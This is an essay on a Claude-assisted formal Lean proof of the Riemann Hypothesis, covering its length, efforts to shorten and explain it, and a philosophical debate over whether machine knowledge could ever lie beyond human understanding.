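Many news reports also gave a length for Alpöge's proof in ordinary prose, but that figure should be treated with caution. He wrote in his note that it would be inappropriate to post an unreadable mass of machine-written text, so he had decided to present only Lean. In a footnote he added, "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* and other reports took this to describe a machine-generated draft.

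On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that the page count was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he finds very large numbers funny and had not expected anybody to take this one literally. He released the code because he had not wanted to attach a machine-written account to the problem and didn't think he could produce a readable one. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote. Anyone can count the lines of code, but there is no evidence that the pages ever existed, so estimates scaled from the page count have no basis.

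Some readers thought he was casting doubt on the proof itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that this puzzled him, and he replied that he wasn't questioning the proof, since it had passed verification days earlier. He did expect most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

### The reading budget

Suppose somebody reads one line of Lean a minute for eight hours every day, without a day off. That is 480 lines a day.

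| Version | Lines of code | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17.4 million | 99 years |
| The original after automatic trimming | about 16 million | 91 years |
| Rewritten to be readable | about 300,000 | 1.7 years |
| Rewritten to be short | about 76,000 | 158 days |

Within days, volunteers tried to trim the proof, using software to delete everything the final theorem doesn't rely on. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the whole. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

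Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, published the two rewritten versions on 25 November with colleagues and Claude. Claude wrote all the code and documentation under the people's direction. Sernau explained that he replaced definitions with what they stand for until he had one long, flat proof, looked for ways to simplify it, and then reorganized the result into definitions. This exposed repetition that the division into files had hidden. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which let him drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, another old problem in number theory. Both versions prove the same results as the original, and independent checkers accepted them.

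The code shrank by a factor of about 230 because Sernau and Claude could replace steps the proof used with fewer or different ones, whereas a trimming program can only delete unused steps.

For five days, people could follow the proof in principle but not in practice. At 2,000 hours a year, reading the original would take nearly three working lives, while the compact version would take about eight months. This supports Deutsch's view, because the proof was too long to read mostly because of how Alpöge and Claude had written it. His critics can answer that people depended on Claude to make it short enough.

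The table's reading times are optimistic. One line a minute is a guess, and the compact version packs more into each line. At ten minutes a line, that version would take more than four years to read. The proof also relies on Mathlib, which has roughly 2.5 million lines, although a reader would need only part of it. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Learning even a portion of that usually takes a mathematician about ten years. For the 76,000-line version, then, learning speed limits a reader more than the proof's length does.

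### What people understand so far

Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the task is to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions. He constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, as x³ has a triple zero at 0. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting multiplicity, so if every solution counts five times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

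Mathematicians can detect multiplicity in a polynomial by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead used a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the step that Alpöge expected to astonish his colleagues. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion.

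Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz summarises in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict, because a nonzero multiple of a million must be at least a million in size, and the conflict eventually yields the exponent 1/2.

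A reader who has followed the last three paragraphs knows roughly why the proof works, but couldn't check it, repair it or use it to prove anything else. Alpöge understands much more of it, but still only part. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he acknowledged limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, a branch of mathematics the proof relies on. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

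Others have begun to do this for him. Rubinstein wrote an exposition with help from Claude and two other AI systems. A version dated 22 November runs to 265 pages, but several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two much longer accounts go through the mathematics step by step. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

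These accounts lack the guarantee that the Lean code has. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. Checking one therefore does not verify the other. An AI translating Lean into English can introduce the same mismatch, so a reader of the 1,155 pages has to judge every argument on its merits.

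Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He put a readable claimed proof about one set of fluid equations first and a readable but incomplete one about another set second. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. A ranking by certainty would probably reverse the order, because computers had checked every step of the Riemann proof.

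Sernau's team stressed that no mathematician had read all of even the shortened version of the proof. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that James Maynard, another Fields medallist, had said no human yet fully understood the proof. The proof had been out for less than two weeks, which is too short a time to show that any of its ideas are beyond a trained number theorist.

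### What a proof is for

Some mathematicians and philosophers think a proof is inadequate if nobody understands it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable and insightful. They start from the idea that someone who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anybody's word. Published proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defence is that a mathematician could in principle expand them into formal proofs with every step spelled out. On that view the formal proof is the ideal, and Alpöge's code should be better than a paper. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may now need a different ideal.

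Their point about relying on other people's word has a fairly good answer. The kernel is small enough for one programmer to read, and the statement of the hypothesis takes a few lines. A sceptic could read both, run the kernel at home, and believe the theorem without trusting Alpöge, Claude or the Lean developers. The sceptic would still have to trust the computer, but it is less likely to make a mistake than a person who has been reading for 158 days.

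Their point about insight is harder to answer. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told *Quanta Magazine* that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so confirming it without explaining why taught them little. But the proof also established many theorems that had depended on that assumption.

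Mathematicians had a similar dispute fifty years ago over the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove in 1879. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours showing that no such map could contain any of them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem, so he thought that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on evidence that computers work, as a physicist relies on an instrument. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues came to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought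 that trusting the computer was similar in form, though better supported.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof. Teller seems right, because what counts as surveyable depends on who is reading. A mind that read a thousand times faster than the person in the table could read Alpöge's original in 36 days. Even some proofs written entirely by people are too long for almost anyone to survey. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills more than ten thousand journal pages, and about a hundred mathematicians contributed to it.

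### Will a shorter proof be an intelligible one?

Many people expect the Riemann proof to become readable as others rewrite it. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, thinks his colleagues could together shorten it to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Alpöge had predicted in his note that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and Sernau's version appeared five days later.

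Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on how programmers understand programs, gives a reason to expect this in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026). He was writing about OpenAI's proofs, but the argument is general. He suggests that one measure of a proof's comprehensibility may be its length for a reader who already knows a shared library of definitions and theorems. Someone can shorten a proof by using concepts from the library or by naming a pattern that recurs in the proof. An AI that fails to introduce such names will write long proofs that are hard to follow. Boolos's inference is an extreme case, since a single concept shortened its proof from an impossible length to about a page.

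Sernau's two versions show that length isn't always a good guide to how hard a text is to understand. The version intended for people is four times as long as the compact one because explanations and a clear structure take up space. Similarly, a page of dense notes can take longer to understand than a chapter. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria other than size.

The four-colour theorem shows that we can't assume every proof will eventually become readable. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a computer could check. But every known proof still needs a computer to work through the cases.

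The Riemann proof looks more promising because it is long for a different reason. Appel and Haken's proof was long because it had many similar cases, and studying one of them teaches a mathematician almost nothing about why the theorem is true, though people understood the overall strategy from the start. Alpöge's code was long because it included a lot of general theory, much of it already known to specialists, and material that Sernau and Claude could merge or remove.

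Alpöge thinks the real simplification will come from new definitions. In Stepanov's simpler setting, mathematicians have an object called H¹ that makes the analogous statement natural, but nobody has found its counterpart for ordinary numbers. He thinks arguments like his own can help mathematicians work out the right definition, and he believes the hypothesis ought to have a simple proof. If he is right, people may one day understand it from a few hundred pages, as students now learn calculus without retracing Newton's steps. He has not proved that a simple proof exists, and some theorems have no short proof in a given system.

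### Finding, checking and understanding

The case separates three abilities that usually go together when a person proves a theorem. Checking took the least work. It required no number theory once the statement was right, and the fastest program finished in about three minutes.

Alpöge's timeline of the work on the proof starts on 6 October, with an idea about determinants that thezvi attributes to OpenAI, and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. Alpöge had been thinking about how to attack the problem since he was a student. He steered Claude towards a setting in which two ideas could work together, and Claude supplied steps that he had not expected. Torres notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Nobody knows whether Alpöge or Claude would have found the proof alone. Together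 they found it after 167 years of failed human attempts, although Alpöge didn't understand all of what they had found.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to test. A person who understands a proof can shorten it, explain it and adapt it to a new problem. Claude has shortened this one and has written explanations that nobody has fully reviewed. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced an extension of the method to zeta functions for two further families of number systems. A check published the next day found that the new code compiles but assumes three outside results, and someone still has to verify that it states them correctly. Whether or not this ability counts as understanding, systems that have it can use the proof before people have learned it. Chess grandmasters were in a similar position when they saw AlphaZero's moves without its reasons,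 but mathematicians have the whole argument in writing.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the problem, was still undecided about the prize in early December. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, its president, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI.

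## Can a difference of degree be as large as the ape–human gap?

Mathematicians can study the Riemann proof for as long as they like, and many expect to understand it before long, but a chimpanzee could have the same pages for life and get nothing from them. Could a machine ever know things that would be as useless to mathematicians as the proof is to the chimpanzee? The answer depends partly on what counts as a gap of the same size, and people who argue about this use at least three different definitions.

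Some have in mind an equal difference in performance, so that on some scale the distance from people to machines matches the distance from apes to people. Others mean that the groups don't overlap, so that the best member of the lower group falls short of ordinary members of the higher one. Martin Rees's comparison with chimpanzees and quantum theory suggests something stronger, that the lower group cannot learn what the higher one knows, however long anybody teaches it. The answer can change with the meaning:

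| Groups | Difference in performance | Overlap | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and people | 11 to 23 times as many trials to find the odd object, but similar scores on some memory tests | Some in working memory, none in conversation | Chimpanzees learn to label up to nine objects but do not work out counting |
| Chess beginners and Carlsen | About 2,000 Elo points | None | Beginners improve for years, and Carlsen was once a beginner |
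| Carlsen and the best engine | Very roughly 800 Elo points | None | Grandmasters learned part of what AlphaZero knew |

The engine's Elo rating is much closer to Carlsen's than a beginner's is. Yet a few people have gone from beginner to Carlsen's level through practice, and nobody expects practice to take anyone from there to the engine's level.

Two groups can differ only in degree and still not overlap. Men's heights roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. On such a curve, the tallest of eight billion men would typically be about 6.3 standard deviations, or 44 centimetres, above average. If men in another population were 44 centimetres taller on average than ours, their average man would be as tall as our tallest, yet have the same anatomy. (Some real men are taller than the curve predicts because of a hormone disorder.)

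It is harder to show that two gaps in performance are equal, because no existing scale gives an ape, a person and a machine meaningful scores for understanding. The remaining test is whether people can learn from the machines. People could still learn from machines that merely outperformed them by a huge margin, as Go professionals have done since 2016. If people couldn't learn from them at all, Deutsch would be wrong in his central claim that people can understand anything that can be understood.

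### The argument for yes

The case for a gap that teaching cannot close can be put in five premises:

1. What a mind actually comes to understand depends on its time, working memory, accuracy and learning speed, as well as on its program.
2. Some ideas demand more of these resources than a given mind has, so no teacher can get that mind to grasp them.
3. Apes fail to learn what people learn largely for this reason.
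4. Some ideas worth having demand more than any person has.
5. Engineers can build minds that have enough.

Deutsch accepts that time and memory limit what minds do, and he expects technology to extend both. The dispute is over whether apes fail because they lack resources, and whether important ideas lie beyond human limits.

The claim that minds could be far more intelligent than people owes much of its popularity to a diagram that Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could be very dangerous. People tend to picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's line has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, with the last two almost touching and a long empty stretch to the right. He reasons that Einstein and the village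 idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by minor genetic adjustments. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, while Hofstadter probably had in mind what the brains achieve. Records of scientific output suggest that a small change in design can make a large difference to achievement, so two minds can be close in design but far apart in what they achieve. The diagram also has no units, and the empty stretch on the right is an assumption. Yudkowsky fills it with superminds from science fiction and admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence.

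One way to measure the range of human ability is to see how long AI takes to cross it. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the pace of AI progress, programs took about fifty years to go from human beginner level to beating every human at chess, and about thirty years at Go. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He did not withdraw his claim about how much room there is above Einstein, and AI's slow progress through the human range is no evidence against it.

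*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, describes three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together, and is strongest on tasks that they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster.

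Only the last of these directly conflicts with Deutsch's view, since he agrees that minds could be faster or more numerous. One objection is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, so people could slowly do anything a quality superintelligence can do. But the person who worked through Stockfish's program by hand for 6,800 years would produce a strong move without learning why it was strong. If understanding means more than getting the right output, quality is more than speed. It might consist of holding twice as many ideas in mind at once, which is still a difference of degree.

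Bostrom also thinks people are unlikely to be anywhere near the top. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he describes humans as probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since we filled that niche by getting there first. This is a good argument that evolution did not perfect the brain, but Deutsch can accept it. If there was a jump to universality, the first species to make it would have just enough hardware to run the program. Bostrom's argument is about how good our hardware is likely to be, and it doesn't settle whether better hardware would lead to ideas that people can't be taught.

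In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy tries to show directly that such ideas exist. He argues that a mind has a finite number of states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. He imagines a program that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is inaccurate, while one that gives all hundred with their weights is accurate but useless.

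Those arguments set too high a standard. A bucket of water also has far more possible states than a brain, yet people understand it well enough to boil it, freeze it and predict its pressure. Understanding something usually means knowing which details to ignore. By Yampolskiy's standard, nobody understands another person either, so the standard can't distinguish people from apes, let alone machines from people.

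Yampolskiy's comparison with children is more persuasive. Parents who explain to a five-year-old where babies come from have to simplify until the answer is barely true, and he expects a superintelligence to face the same problem with us. But the five-year-old will understand the full answer in ten years, so the comparison needs ideas that people would never grow into. He suggests that any idea requiring an IQ above 250 would qualify, because nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and on a bell curve about one person in 10²³ would reach it. The best of eight billion people would score about 195, so there is no one for a score of 250 to rank, and it doesn't describe any amount of ability.

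Other critics of Deutsch argue that a limit on quantity is a limit on kind. No brain has unlimited memory, so some programs will not fit into it, and some explanations may not either. Having the right kind of mind doesn't help with explanations that don't fit. These critics conclude that humans never made the jump to universality, because it would require infinite memory.

This is right about a brain on its own, but people can write things down. A theory that is too long to remember is no obstacle if its parts can be read one at a time. The argument is stronger when it concerns how many ideas a person must relate at one moment, which is the limit that Halford's academics ran into. If some important idea consists of eight things that depend on one another, and nobody can find a way to group them, then extra paper won't help anyone to see it whole. Whether any such idea exists is what the fourth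 premise asserts, and so far the critics have not produced one. (They could hardly be expected to, since a person who could state it clearly might already understand it.)

### Patel's challenge

Patel's main objection in *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (17 January 2022) is that Deutsch's theory can't explain why some animals are clever and some people are not. If explaining is an all-or-nothing ability, animals should have none of it and people should all have the same amount.

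The podcast episode *Universality and IQ* treats the essay as a defence of IQ theory against Deutsch's admirers. One of these admirers, Brett Hall, holds that universality implies everybody has an equal capacity to learn. A second episode, *Computational and Explanatory Universality (IQ part 2)*, criticises Patel's alternative, which he calls the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis", but credits him with admitting that it has problems.

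Hall's view is much easier to attack than Deutsch's. Turing's universal machines can all compute the same things, but one may take a second to do what takes another a century, so equal universality does not imply equal learning speed. Deutsch himself makes exceptions for brain damage and for tasks that use up all of a person's memory or speed, and these are enough to make Hall's conclusion false.

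In the interview, Patel pressed Deutsch about animals. A cat that wants to get through a door may climb onto a counter and leap at the handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. Patel thought this looked like guessing a theory and testing it. Deutsch replied that a wolf running through a forest also meets an arrangement of trees that no wolf has seen before, and that its genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with this. He thought the cat's leap came from the same sort of program. By contrast, he said, a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse. An animal's genes could easily supply the trick of doing so, he said, if its ancestors had needed it often enough.

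This explains the cat, but it would explain almost any clever animal. Deutsch did make a testable claim, that the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. Apes fit this claim less well than wolves might. Chimpanzees get better at matching relations after learning tokens for "same" and "different", so what they can work out depends on their experience. This is some evidence that they have a limited ability to learn ideas, which Patel wanted Deutsch to concede.

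### The argument for no

Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind. If he is right, the ape–human gap comes from the program the brain runs, so it isn't evidence that a shortage of resources can put ideas out of reach.

To show how little memory people use at once, he pointed out that he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano while talking to Patel. This shows that a person could hold a conversation with less long-term storage, but not that a person could manage with an ape's working memory, the resource the capacity account relies on most.

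Surgery provides better evidence for Deutsch. To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had this operation as children, and all six had good language skills. Half a human cortex has about eight billion neurons, close to the usual estimates for a gorilla or an orang-utan. The six were unusually capable, and many other patients have lasting difficulties. But if a person can talk, read and reason with about as many cortical neurons as a gorilla has, the number of neurons can't be what separates the species. The difference might be in how the neurons connect, which one could describe as either program or capacity.

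Deutsch added that transferring a human mind to an ape would be highly immoral, because it would create "a person inside deficient brain hardware". He concedes a lot by calling the hardware deficient. If this person could hold only two things in mind at once, then on Cantlon and Piantadosi's account they could not notice the repetition in ABAB. They would be a universal explainer who could explain very little. Deutsch thinks they would do much better. Here the program is the same and only the resources differ, so the dispute about degree comes down to how far this imaginary person would fall short, and nobody can run the experiment to find out.

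Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* takes the idea of a jump further than Deutsch does. It draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith to argue that human intelligence could not lie on a spectrum of primate cleverness, so a break in evolution must have produced it. It adds that intelligence with language reaches a ceiling because natural selection can no longer act on further improvements. Even if that is correct, it applies only to what evolution can produce, because engineers can detect and deliberately select for improvements that natural selection cannot act on.

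The AI researcher François Chollet expects a ceiling for a different reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In more recent posts on X, he describes it as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, since no one can extract more from evidence than it contains. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where eventually there is little left to improve. He does not think people have reached the bound. He grants that machines will have faster processing, larger working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

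A rough calculation suggests that on very simple tasks people are close to the bound on learning speed. In the experiment on bonobos and the order of two stimuli, each trial told the learner only whether a response was right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. Picking one rule out of about a thousand takes ten bits, and so at least ten trials. The five people took about 22, so if they began with about a thousand possible rules in mind, a perfect learner could have been only about twice as fast. The bonobos failed to learn the rule, so on this task a machine could not be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of bonobos.

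A thousand rules is a guess, though, and nobody knows the figure for physics. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. If he is right, a better learner could have reached general relativity from far fewer observations. Chollet and Yudkowsky agree that there is a best possible ratio but disagree about how close people are to it. Neither has measured it for any serious science.

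Even a perfect ratio would limit only how much a mind learns from each piece of experience. A machine no more efficient than a person could learn a thousand times as much from a thousand times as much experience, as AlphaGo did from its simulated games. So Chollet's argument covers only learning speed per example, and for lifespan and working memory he relies on tools to make up for human limits.

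### Explanatory Optimism

Research into how neural networks compute their answers depends on people being able to understand the findings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In their account, people do not yet understand some of the concepts a machine uses but could learn them from a good explanation. Others may be alien concepts, which affect what the machine does but which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

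The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to one Turing machine simulating another, and credit Deutsch with a closely related view. They don't define the complexity class, and they say they offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true.

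The strong form claims that people are universal in principle, given sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. A person with limited resources could still understand almost nothing. Which concepts are alien to a person should therefore depend on their resources. Let C(T) be the concepts that some person can learn in T hours with the best available teaching. Deutsch holds that every concept belongs to C(T) for some T. He could be right even if many important concepts are missing when T is 100,000 hours, the length of a working life, which is all his critics need to claim.

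Even if the weak form is true, the gap could matter a great deal. If people understood 95% of what a machine did, the remaining 5% might contain its best ideas. The experiment with AlphaZero's chess concepts can't settle this, because it looked only for teachable ones.

### What the differences among people show

Patel and other critics of Deutsch often start from the differences among people. They argue that if brains as similar as Einstein's and the village idiot's produce such different achievements, a brain or machine that differed more should achieve far more. On this reasoning, a modest difference in resources has a very large effect on achievement.

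*The Range of Human Intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2015) examined this inference and concluded that the human range is large compared with the space below it, as measured by tasks people care about, but that this reveals little about how fast AI will progress. People may vary for reasons unrelated to how much more intelligence is possible. Suppose a factory makes a thousand identical bicycles and a careless driver damages a few parts of each on the way to the shop. Their speeds will range from the maximum to zero. A buyer could infer from this spread that the parts matter, but not how fast a motorcycle could go.

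If harmful mutations, illness and poor schooling cause most of the differences among people, Einstein may just have had fewer of these problems. He would then be near the limit of the human design, but not of other designs. If people with larger working memories or faster learning keep achieving more, with no sign of a limit, that supports the critics. Follow-up studies of gifted children found no such limit within the top 1%, though they measured achievement and could not separate the effects of memory from those of motivation.

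Ordinary people can learn much that only a few could have discovered, such as calculus, and apes cannot. The variation among humans therefore suggests that a difference of degree can produce a large difference in performance, but it gives almost no evidence that one can produce a gap that teaching can't close.

Learning speed alone doesn't explain why apes cannot learn calculus either. If a student needs 2,000 hours of mathematics, from counting onwards, to reach calculus, a learner 11 times as slow would need 22,000 hours and one 23 times as slow would need 46,000. Both would fit within a working life of 100,000 hours. Yet Ai, the chimpanzee who learned numerals in Kyoto, did not get past the earliest part of this mathematics. Either the ratio of learning times grows as the subject gets harder, or apes run into a threshold, or they lack part of the program. The bonobos' failure to distinguish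 the order of two stimuli, where the ratio was already above 90, fits all three explanations.

The critics can still claim that a threshold of this kind lies above people as well as above apes. The ape evidence makes that possible, but it doesn't show whether there is another threshold or where it would be.

### Extending the mind with technology

Deutsch's answer to almost every argument about resources is that people can use technology to add more. Patel objected in the interview that expanding a brain might be neither easy nor unlimited. Deutsch's book concludes that "humans and AIs will never be other than equal" "in every important sense", a qualification the mathematician Haggstrom (2022) finds unconvincing. The claim seems to depend on the extensions arriving in time to matter.

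A deeper objection is that the understanding would belong to the enlarged system, of which the person is only a part. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Many philosophers replied that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself still does not. Similarly, a person who supervises a machine that understands some theory may not understand the theory.

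*The Extended Mind* (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) defended the opposite view with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. It argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because, when he looks up a museum's address, it plays the same role as another person's memory. It required that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. Those conditions suit an address book but not 17 million lines of Lean, which Alpöge trusts and can search but cannot take in.

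A mathematician who has worked through a long proof on paper can put the paper aside and still explain the main idea, but someone who finds the sign of a five-way interaction by doing 31 subtractions is left with only the sign. Einstein's remark about his pencil fits the first case well, because the pencil helped him reach thoughts that he could then have without it.

People also absorb information from their tools slowly. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second in most tasks, and a few times faster when reading. At 40 bits a second, 100,000 hours of reading would bring in about 1.8 gigabytes. However large an external memory is, its owner will absorb only about that much of it. Even this is a high estimate, since few people read for a whole working life, though a gigabyte of well-chosen ideas is still a lot.

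An implant like the one Deutsch imagines for someone born without the part of the brain needed for love might avoid the bottleneck. If it fitted smoothly into the brain, the person would really understand more. They might be unable to explain the new ideas to anyone without the implant, just as an adult can't explain semiconductors to the five-year-old they used to be. We don't conclude from this that children and adults have different kinds of mind. But unlike a child, an adult who refused the implant wouldn't grow into understanding the new ideas, so the gap would be real for them.

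If enough rewiring would let an ape's brain run a human mind, then technology could close the ape–human gap, yet everyone agrees that this gap exists. So a gap between people and machines could also exist even if technology could close it. Deutsch's supporters can reasonably reply that an ape would need somebody else to want the change, design it and carry it out, while people could do this for themselves. This difference is important, but it lasts only as long as people understand enough to choose their own technological extensions. If they had to ask a machine to design the implant and trust what it told them about the effects, they would be closer to the ape's position, though they could still ask questions and refuse.

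### The premise each side most needs

If Deutsch is right that apes lack the program, his critics lose their only precedent for a difference of degree this large, but a shortage of resources might still leave as wide a gap between people and machines. Their argument does require that some important ideas demand more resources than any person has, even when taught in the best possible way. To support that premise, they would need an idea that machines demonstrably use and that able people have studied for years with good explanations, without any of them becoming able to use it. Neither AlphaZero's chess nor the Riemann proof is an example yet, because the four grandmasters studied only a few puzzles each and mathematicians have had the proof for only a few weeks.

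Deutsch's position depends most on the premise that every explanation can be shortened or divided until it fits into a human life. His argument from universality doesn't establish this, because it allows unlimited time. Calculus, Newton's laws and the short proof of Boolos's inference offer some support, but people chose them as examples because somebody had managed to shorten them. Failures are harder to count, because a theory that nobody managed to simplify usually reaches students in fragments or not at all. If he relies on implants for explanations that don't fit, he also needs the enhanced person to count as one of us.
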